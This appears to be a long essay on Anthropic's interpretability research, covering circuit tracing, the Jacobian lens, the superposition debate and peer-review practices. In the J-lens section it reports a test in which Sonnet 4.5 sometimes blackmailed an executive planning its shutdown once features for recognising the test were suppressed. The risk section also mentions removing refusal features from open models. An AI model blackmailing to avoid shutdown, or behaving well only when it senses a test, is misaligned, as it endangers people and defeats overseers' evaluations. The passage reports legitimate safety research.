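*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the circuit-tracing method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported what the team found with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) covered both method and findings.

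| | 2025 methods paper | 2025 findings paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length with appendices | Over 20,000 words | Over 20,000 words | Over 45,000 words |
| Authors | 27 | 27 | 16 |
| Marked contributors | 8 core | 1 lead, 7 core | 3 core |
| People named for comments on drafts | 35 | 35 | 26 |
| Main model studied | An 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

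At 500 words a page, the 2026 paper would fill about 90 pages, roughly ten times the usual limit for the main text of a conference paper. Together, the 2025 papers are nearly as long.

Both 2025 papers have the same 27 authors, and the same eight people did most of the work. Emmanuel Ameisen was first author of the methods paper, and Jack Lindsey was lead contributor to the findings paper. For the 2026 paper, slides of the same title by Liang (2026) list Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Lindsey as core contributors.

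The 2026 paper has 11 fewer authors, though not necessarily fewer contributors. Its acknowledgements list Chris Olah and Kelley Rivoire for leadership, Tom Conerly and Adam Jermyn for reviewing, and Brian Chen for help with publishing. All five were authors in 2025, when the contribution statements had a "Support and Leadership" heading. The team seems to have become stricter about who counts as an author, at least for this paper. In 2021, the team's author list was closer to a list of Anthropic's staff.

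Adam Pearce and Gurnee built the interactive displays for the 2026 paper. Both had been core contributors in 2025, when the contribution statements had a separate heading for the interactive graph interface. Lindsey and colleagues called that interface one of their most important contributions, because the raw data were of little use without it.

A host of Latent Space complained that the 2025 work had three different names. Ameisen explained that it included a paper on the method, a paper on the findings and, "confusingly", a blog post called *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A two-minute video was aimed at a very wide audience. Ameisen thought several levels of detail worked well for such a complicated subject. The 2026 paper also had a blog version, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which leaves out the mathematics and most of the experiments.

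### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in a model but doesn't show how they produce features in later layers, because layers of neurons lie in between. For the 2025 papers, the researchers trained a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and helps predict what the neurons add at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

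The researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". The best version for the 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases that Ameisen and colleagues tested. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the missing activity back as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a simple sum. For example, an earlier feature with strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1. The team draws these contributions as an *attribution graph*, in which the nodes are mostly features and the lines show how much each contributes to the next.

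In one example, Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with those for California, its output changed to "Sacramento".

They also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they studied.

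Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. The examples show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often the model uses it.

### What a reader can check in the Dallas graph

The paper shows a simplified diagram of the Dallas example, with similar features grouped together, beside the interactive graph that the researchers used themselves. Readers can select a feature, see passages of public text that activate it, and follow its connections.

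Readers can use the interactive report to test its simplified account. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, so its label is only roughly right. Some Dallas features promote "Austin" without going through Texas, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. Another feature makes "Austin" less likely. The paper's text mentions these details, but the diagram leaves them out.

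Few people will check this carefully, because the interface takes time to learn and even the researchers usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph.

Readers also see only part of each graph, because the standard pruning procedure removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and, with them, about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. For the findings paper, the researchers pruned the graphs a second time and tagged nodes of interest to keep them in. This made the graphs easier to explore, but the people who proposed an explanation also helped choose the evidence that readers can test it against. The error nodes can't be interpreted, and the largest Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

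The graphs also leave out how the attention heads choose which earlier tokens to use. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Induction heads do this matching, as the team had explained in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that the new method might look like a step backwards here. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an account of attention to the graphs.

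The most serious limit is that the graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku itself. The evidence about Haiku comes from experiments such as the California swap. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments, or change Dallas to Houston in the prompt and look at the new activations, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. They have to trust that the team reported its experiments accurately and that this prompt isn't unusual.

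### The Jacobian lens

The 2026 paper uses a simpler tool, which reads the list of numbers that a transformer builds up for each token, layer by layer. The model converts the final layer's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to the lists in earlier layers. It often produces nonsense there because the model doesn't yet represent information in its final format.

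The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for the change of format. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change to the list *h* at layer *l* and token position *t* affects the final list at the same position and every later one, *t*′. They average the results over all these positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The result is a matrix, or table of numbers, for each layer. To read a list from a layer, they multiply the list by that layer's matrix and then apply the model's usual last step. This ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the list tends to make the model produce each token, now or later.

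The average matters because the researchers want to know what the model could say in general. Suppose one pattern raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, while another raises it by 100 in a single prompt and has no effect in the other 999. In that prompt the second pattern looks 50 times as important, but its average effect is only 0.1.

An interactive figure in the paper shows the lens's results when Sonnet 4.5 follows the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply". Readers can see the top-ranked word for each token and layer, and follow a chosen word through the model. "Halfway" and "done" rank highly at some points, though neither is in the prompt or the answer. The figure also shows that the results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, which a short list of striking words would have hidden.

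The lens picks out patterns that the researchers call the *J-space*. It makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold a few dozen concepts at once. In one test, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and when they replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When they removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

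They compared this to the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work outside awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can use.

The lens may also help with safety tests. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. The model never blackmailed the executive in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed such words. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test.

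The lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some results make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. They also warned that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space.

### Experts who read the drafts

The acknowledgements in the 2025 papers list 35 people who commented on an early version. They include Anthropic colleagues as well as Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Yaniv Nikankin, whose account of how models do arithmetic the papers discuss. The acknowledgements don't describe what these people criticised or what the team changed.

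The team thanked three colleagues for reviewing the 2026 paper and 23 other people, mostly philosophers and scientists who study consciousness, for feedback. Of these people, only Nanda and Tom McGrath had also commented on the 2025 drafts. The team published three invited commentaries separately, in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

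Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the draft with Lindsey over several rounds in late May and early June. They objected that the team had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the workspace in human brains. They also thought that about 25 concepts at once was too many, since human working memory holds three or four items.

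In further analyses, the team gave the model ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settled on one possibility. The team also found that the many active words belonged to only about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages they added after seeing these results. They accepted that the J-space has limited capacity, but not that its limits are known to resemble those of people.

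Dehaene and Naccache called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They know the theory as well as anyone, but they also have a stake in the finding, because it supports their life's work. Nanda's commentary is a more independent check on the method, because it includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model. Four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious wrote the third commentary. Unlike a journal's reviewers, none of the commentators could have stopped publication.

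### Code, tools and extensions

In 2025, the team published the code for the interactive graphs alongside the papers, with instructions for training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues also estimated the cost of training transcoders for two open Google models. On one Nvidia H100 chip, a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the 9B version. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is $630 and about $11,500, so a university group could easily afford the first and could afford the second with some planning.

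Outsiders got a ready-made tool nine weeks later, on May 29, when Anthropic (2025) released a library for producing attribution graphs on open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, built it with the outside group Decode Research. According to its download page (PyPI, *circuit-tracer*), the library uses the same display as the original papers and lets users change the strength of features. Readers can therefore run the kind of experiment on an open model that they can't repeat on Claude.

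The website Neuronpedia hosted the tool so that people could use it without installing anything. Lin (2025) described this in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* as the site's first collaboration with Anthropic. Latent Space had recorded its interview with Ameisen about a month earlier but held it until the tool was released.

Other groups soon extended the work. Neuronpedia listed transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. It also listed a training library for people with few chips, made by the research group EleutherAI, and a two-part video course by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. The Gemma and Llama models are far smaller than Claude, so the extensions test the method better than the findings about Haiku.

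The 2026 release included the code, the prompts from the experiments and a Neuronpedia demonstration from the start. The lens is also much easier to reproduce than a transcoder because it doesn't require training a second network. Piotrowski, by then an author, wrote the first implementation of the lens with Gurnee and prepared the public code.

### Press coverage and the claim that Claude is conscious

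Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, linked to both 2025 papers on the day they appeared and highlighted the finding that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. MIT Technology Review also covered the work, but its article was behind a paywall. Downes, in a blog post named after the findings paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore recommended the original, which was free.

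The 2026 paper caused more confusion. In an article for IBM, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) reported that both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious like people. But Anthropic had written in its blog post that "none of this tells us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are".

Gurnee and colleagues distinguished between two meanings of consciousness. Access consciousness means that someone can report a piece of information and use it to reason. Phenomenal consciousness means having subjective experience. The paper is about access consciousness, and they took no position on how it relates to phenomenal consciousness.

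Readers probably missed this because Anthropic's blog post wrote of Claude's "mind" and "thoughts", and compared the J-space to a theory that many people know only as a theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache went further than the paper. In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, so a model with a real workspace would be conscious in that sense. They still warned against drawing close parallels with people, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its experiences. Other theories tie consciousness to biology or to the physical structure of the brain, and the experiments have no bearing on those.

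Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the global workspace paper doesn't demonstrate that Claude has or lacks subjective experiences.

Some coverage also exaggerated how new the lens was. The logit lens already worked in some of the later layers, and the 2025 papers had traced intermediate steps in Haiku, yet Bergmann wrote that nobody had previously been able to make sense of a model's intermediate stages until near the end.

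### Whether publishing is risky

Interpretability research could help people build more powerful models as well as safer ones, as Nanda had worried in 2023.

The 2026 paper is more concerning than the 2025 papers because it includes a way to train models. In *counterfactual reflection training*, developers teach a model what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The researchers trained a model to give reflections about ethical principles, and it then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Gurnee and colleagues described the technique as general-purpose, though they don't know how widely it works. A developer might be able to use it to make a model check its code more carefully, for example, which would make the model more capable.

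One reply is that such insights add little to what companies already gain from larger models and more data. Ameisen told Latent Space that researchers can often get better results by adding computing power and data than by thinking hard about a design inspired by the brain. He was explaining why engineers can move into research, not defending publication. If he is right, an explanation of how Haiku plans a rhyme is unlikely to help a competitor much. But a single good idea can matter, as the transformer did.

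People might also use these methods to remove safeguards, for instance by suppressing the features involved in refusing harmful requests. They can't do this to Claude without its weights. They could do it to an open model, but other researchers had published a way to control refusals before the 2025 papers, so the added risk there is probably small.

The safety benefits are uncertain too. Lindsey and colleagues warned that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. But publication has already let Nanda replicate some of the 2026 results and other groups extend the 2025 method. These benefits seem worth the small risk of publishing tools that read a model's activity. The case for publishing the training technique is weaker, because developers can use it to change what a model does without understanding why it works.

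## Superposition, a claim checked without formal peer review

Superposition is probably the most influential idea in the team's papers. Its standard reference, *Toy Models of Superposition*, came out on the Thread and as a preprint in September 2022, without formal peer review. The paper helped persuade much of the field to stop studying single neurons and train sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea in 2020 and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the best-known example of superposition was a mistake.

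### What the small networks did

Elhage and colleagues used artificial data so that they would know exactly which concepts a network had to represent. Each input *x* was a list of numbers, one per concept. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter one, *h*, and then restore it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

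*W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduced the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on important concepts counting for more.

Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many concepts as *h* had numbers. With it, the network began to overlap concepts once they were rare enough. The smallest case, with two equally important concepts and a single number for *h*, shows why. The network could keep one concept and drop the other. It could store them with opposite signs, so that the ReLU separates them unless both are present. Or it could store their sum and guess half of it for each. If *b* is zero, the average squared errors (calculated here for both concepts together) are:

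| Chance that each concept is present | Keep one | Opposite signs | Store the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Giving the two concepts opposite signs works best when they are rare, because the network makes errors only when both occur at once. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks switched abruptly between arrangements as the concepts became rarer, and called this a phase change.

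"Toy Models of Superposition" also showed that a network can calculate with overlapping concepts as well as store them. The team trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Giving each input its own neurons takes two per input, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs that way. When each input was present 30% of the time, each neuron still handled a single input, but at 0.1% every neuron handled a mixture of inputs.

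### What the paper conjectured about real networks

Elhage and colleagues said they had shown that superposition occurs "in certain toy models". Their case for real networks was that these resemble the toy models. Both have mixed neurons, often in the same layer as clean ones. In the image model InceptionV1, mixed neurons become more common in later layers. Those layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges detected earlier, so the toy model would predict more overlap there. Early neurons in language models are extremely mixed, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German.

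All of this could also be true if mixed neurons had a cause other than superposition. Suppose a network represents one concept by activating two neurons together, and a second by raising one and lowering the other. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the network has only two concepts for two neurons, and they don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their discussion of neuroscience. A later forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which its author wrote in about 12 hours, describes this case and two other ways to get mixed neurons without superposition.

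The 2022 paper also listed as an open question whether any statistical test could detect superposition. It said superposition would probably occur in real networks too, but was much less confident that the geometric patterns it reported would.

Many readers treated the matter as more settled. AISafety.info's beginner introduction, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It says that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron "just happened" to get both. In July 2024 a member of the team wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier they would have called superposition the field's most important problem, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. Theorists still use the model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026)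 studies a version in which all concepts are equally important.

### The comments printed with the paper

The authors chose the first commentators themselves. They wrote that they had invited several outside researchers with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and that Distill's 2019 discussion article was one of their models. They added other comments later. The main replications and extensions were:

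| Commentators | Affiliation at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Redwood Research | Reproduced the plots in two sections and one from a third; found that the phase changes depend on the activation function |
| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Reproduced two sections; solved the case of two concepts and one number exactly |
| Jeffrey Wu, Dan Mossing | OpenAI | Reproduced plots from three sections |
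| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Future of Humanity Institute | Reproduced some of the main graphs |
| Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Reproduced two sections |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer | Independent, MIRI and Anthropic | Reproduced several results; trained toy networks with clean neurons |

This was more than most journal reviewers do. The outside researchers also wrote their own code from an early draft, so a bug in the team's programs could not have produced the same results for everyone. McGrath found that a network will sometimes store the sum of two concepts even when they are unrelated, which the team had missed. This is the best arrangement in the first row of the table above.

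But the commentators mostly tested the part of the paper that was easiest to check, confirming that small networks trained on artificial data behave as it describes. None of them went back to InceptionV1. Researchers at Conjecture did try sparse autoencoders on a small language model, but got no clear result.

Neel Nanda's comment came closest to a test that the theory could have failed. Researchers had trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello. They could recover the position of the pieces from its activations, but not with a simple linear method. This seemed to contradict the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using different concepts. Nanda found that the model represented pieces as "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white, and that a linear method could read these. The result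 supports the assumption about directions, which underlies superposition, but not the claim that real networks overlap unrelated concepts in their neurons.

The commentators had connections to the team or to Anthropic. Schiefer was an author of the paper, Nanda had worked at Anthropic, and Jermyn and Wu later joined the company. Cammarata had also given detailed feedback on a draft. These connections did not necessarily bias them, and in such a small field most qualified reviewers would have had similar ones.

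### Outside work after publication

The follow-up papers on sparse autoencoders got the same kind of scrutiny. Nanda released an open-source replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, the same month the team published it. According to *transformer circuits*, an index of forum posts, another researcher released one a year later for an Anthropic paper on crosscoders, a related method that can compare two models.

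Others pointed out weaknesses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look much smaller. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that converting the damage into computing power was hard to get right. *Methodological disaster zone*, a blog post on a Stanford website, mentions that autoencoders did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in models and steering the models' behaviour.

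These exchanges were about how well the method works, and they could not establish why neurons look mixed. An autoencoder with more features than neurons can split up a neuron's responses whether or not the network treats them as separate. The same problem affects *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which used autoencoders to find curve detectors that researchers had missed and to divide some mixed neurons into cleaner features. Its results fit superposition but don't rule out other explanations.

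*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested real language models more directly, searching seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for the neurons that represent more than 100 known concepts. Early layers seemed to use overlapping combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to a single concept. So there was already evidence before 2026 that one explanation might not fit the whole network.

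### Cammarata's case against the vision example

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit described in *Zoom In*. They thought the network was storing the car among unrelated dog neurons, and that later neurons would recover it from the combination of those neurons. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. The car circuit was the only one of its kind they published and the only one he ever saw.

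He also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector for a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable ones there in the original network. He therefore thinks the late layers looked incoherent because of the old network's design and the weak tools for studying it.

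He also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars, while those in larger versions distinguished between kinds of car. If networks overlap unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should instead have had more mixed neurons. This result is better evidence than the cleaned-up last layer, because superposition and Cammarata's account predict different results here.

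The evidence is still weaker than the percentages make it look. Cammarata decided what counted as interpretable, and he had a theory to defend. An interpretable new network also doesn't prove why the old one was hard to interpret, so he retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons. They seemed to start responding to related things one step at a time, which he calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". People can connect almost any two things in enough small steps, so such an explanation is convincing only if researchers have observed those steps during training.

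Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He calls this audit preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

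Some researchers praised the essay extravagantly, and one called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford said it amounted to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. His objection would hold even if Cammarata were right about superposition.

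### Goodfire's companion paper and a reply

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied more systematic evidence on November 10. Its five authors include Tom McGrath, who had replicated the toy models in 2022, and Cammarata.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents described what individual neurons do, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons do respond to several unrelated things.

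A mixture-of-experts model is also a favourable place to look for clean neurons. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so a clean result there fits either theory. Cammarata reports similar results for ordinary models, but only in his preliminary audit.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post, responded 18 days later. It tested 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary ones, and measured how many neurons each had to keep if the error could rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models are thus sparser in relative terms, but researchers have more active neurons to make sense of. This doesn't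 refute Cammarata, since a network can have many active neurons that are each easy to understand, but it does make the outlook for understanding a whole model less rosy.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, complained that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether Goodfire's methods work on their unpublished designs, though it seemed reasonable to expect that some of them would. Goodfire also had a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

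### The test from Anthropic's own Fellows Program

The next challenge came from Shone and Dunlap (2026), whom Anthropic was supporting through its Fellows Program. They studied open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they published on November 23 on the company's Alignment Science Blog, not on the Thread.

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron does once it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running list for that token. They interpreted these contributions with the Jacobian lens, the team's tool for finding the words that a pattern makes more likely. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

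One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though its inputs alone make it look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

If neurons combined concepts arbitrarily, a neuron that fired for one concept would often promote the other too, and later layers would have to cancel the mistake. The low figure therefore counts against arbitrary mixing. But it is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it depends on a lens that can identify only concepts that fit in one token. The lens also gives mostly noise in early layers, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had found overlap. The researchers also had to decide which concepts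 were unrelated. And a neuron that adds "John" for two reasons may still make it harder to work out which concept the model is processing.

They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So someone would still have to combine evidence from many neurons to find out what a model knows.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

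### The team's study of interference weights

The team had continued to build on superposition. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked at connections between features that serve no purpose and arise only because many connections are compressed into a small space. In August 2026 the team looked for these "interference weights" in a real transformer.

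*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and predictions, which gave about 331 million "virtual" weights. They estimated how much each weight affected the model's predictions and, for a sample of the weights, whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse.

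When the model reads "IN" in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from that token raises the probability of the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can only make predictions worse, so training would not have produced it for its own sake. Many connections hardly mattered. Removing the least effective 70% increased the prediction error by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. But the researchers estimated that the helpful connections still outnumbered the model's 2.9 million parameters, which leaves a lot to interpret.

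The study assumes that neurons are mixed and replaces them with transcoder features, so it can't settle the argument with Goodfire, whose essay appeared two months later. But its finding about connections doesn't depend on that assumption. The model's running list for each token has 256 numbers, while its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. At most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if every token has its own direction, many must overlap.

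In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In this view, a typical transformer uses something like superposition in the running list, where compression is needed much more, but not in its neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This is an opinion based partly on toy models, but it fits the evidence from both Goodfire and Anthropic better than the claim that networks are either tangled or clean throughout.

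The 2022 results on toy networks still stand, since nobody has disputed them. The claim about neurons in InceptionV1 now looks doubtful. In language models, superposition is well supported in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but it is probably less common in neurons than researchers assumed. Sparse autoencoders could still be useful, especially for the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. The largest autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* worked on the residual stream.

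### Speed, length and interactive figures

The case for self-publishing *Toy Models* is weaker than it first appears. Supporters of self-publication argue that journals are slow, keep papers short and can't print interactive figures. But peer review needn't delay a paper, because authors can post a preprint and submit it to a journal at the same time. Sharkey and colleagues did this with their review of the field, which they posted in January 2025 and published in a journal that September. Researchers could read it in the meantime, and the peer reviewers' reports are on a public website.

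The paper's length would have been an obstacle at a conference, since it fills more than 40 pages as a PDF, several times the usual limit for the main text. A shorter version might have kept the main experiment and cut the long discussion of what remained unknown, which has aged well. But some journals accept long papers, including the one that published Sharkey and colleagues. Interactive figures mattered less here than in the circuit-tracing papers, because readers can follow the argument in the PDF.

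The website also let the authors keep adding to the paper after publication. They published replications beside the original claims and linked to later work, including a paper by Redwood that analysed a similar model. A journal article usually isn't updated this way, and readers have to find the replies themselves.

The 2026 dispute also moved quickly because everyone involved self-published. Within seven weeks, researchers had produced an essay, a technical paper, a test on 23 models and two studies by Fellows. But Cammarata's essay went viral, while the reply that tested 23 models had no comments on LessWrong in its first days. A journal editor would have sent both to the same number of reviewers, however famous the author.

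### Independence, credit and access

An editor's main advantage is independence. The interpretability team picked the first commentators on *Toy Models*, answered them and controlled the page. Nothing suggests that the team left out a hostile comment, but readers cannot check. An editor could also have chosen a reviewer who doubted the whole approach. None of the printed comments is from such a reviewer.

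The strongest case for formal review concerns credit to earlier work. The September 2022 preprint traces the superposition hypothesis to research on mixed neurons, including *Zoom In*. The current web version instead cites work by Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference the team knows of. Arora's group had suggested that the list of numbers representing a word with several meanings might be a superposition of the lists for each meaning. After publication, readers pointed out other connections to earlier research, and the team added those too. The team gave credit quickly once it knew of the earlier work, but the preprint still gives the older account.

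A reviewer who worked on language might well have known about Arora's paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, help explain why the team and its commentators didn't think of it in time. They describe how a separate mechanistic interpretability community grew up alongside the older one in natural language processing, which had been studying the insides of language models for years. They found four uses of the word "mechanistic": a narrow one that requires a claim about causes, a broader one that covers any study of a model's internals, one that refers to a cultural movement, and one that refers to the whole field.

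Saphra and Wiegreffe blame this confusion on a deep divide between the two communities. The team's way of publishing can't have caused the divide alone, but inviting comments from people the team already knew did little to reduce it. Anonymous review might have brought in someone from the other community.

Peer review also matters for academic careers. A doctoral student may need accepted papers to graduate or get a job, and a comment on a company's website is unlikely to count as one. Academics did take part, and a comment by Fred Zhang of Berkeley gives a mathematical explanation for a pattern the team had noticed but not explained. But it appears near the end of someone else's very long page. Established researchers at Anthropic can do without formal recognition more easily than the students who might check their work.

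### Would ordinary review have caught the problem?

Reviewers of *Toy Models* would probably have found the missing credit. They might also have objected that resemblance is weak evidence for a claim about real networks. *Toy Models* already said that it was very unclear what would generalise, so reviewers would probably have asked for a more cautious passage about InceptionV1 rather than rejected the paper. Later readers could still have left out the caveat and treated the hypothesis as a fact.

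Peer reviewers almost certainly wouldn't have discovered that the car circuit had another explanation. Cammarata had known the circuit since 2019, and it still took him many months, with a retrained network and better tools, to find it. He didn't spot the mistake when he commented on the draft in 2022, so an outside reviewer with a few weeks and no access to the original experiments would have had little chance.

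The possible mistake also first appeared in a journal. *Zoom In* was published in Distill, in a thread with a lighter admission process than the rest of the journal, and presented its claims as speculative. A sceptical reviewer in 2020 could have asked for a second example of a feature spreading over unrelated neurons, or for evidence that any later neuron recombined the car feature. InceptionV1 was public and small enough to study, so the researchers could have looked for both before the example became famous.

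## The change of priorities announced in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced on the Thread that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses less on taking neural networks apart completely and more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The post mostly made official a shift that had taken place over the previous year. Anthropic had already written on the team's web page in November that early work had mapped models' mechanisms and that researchers were increasingly applying their methods to real models.

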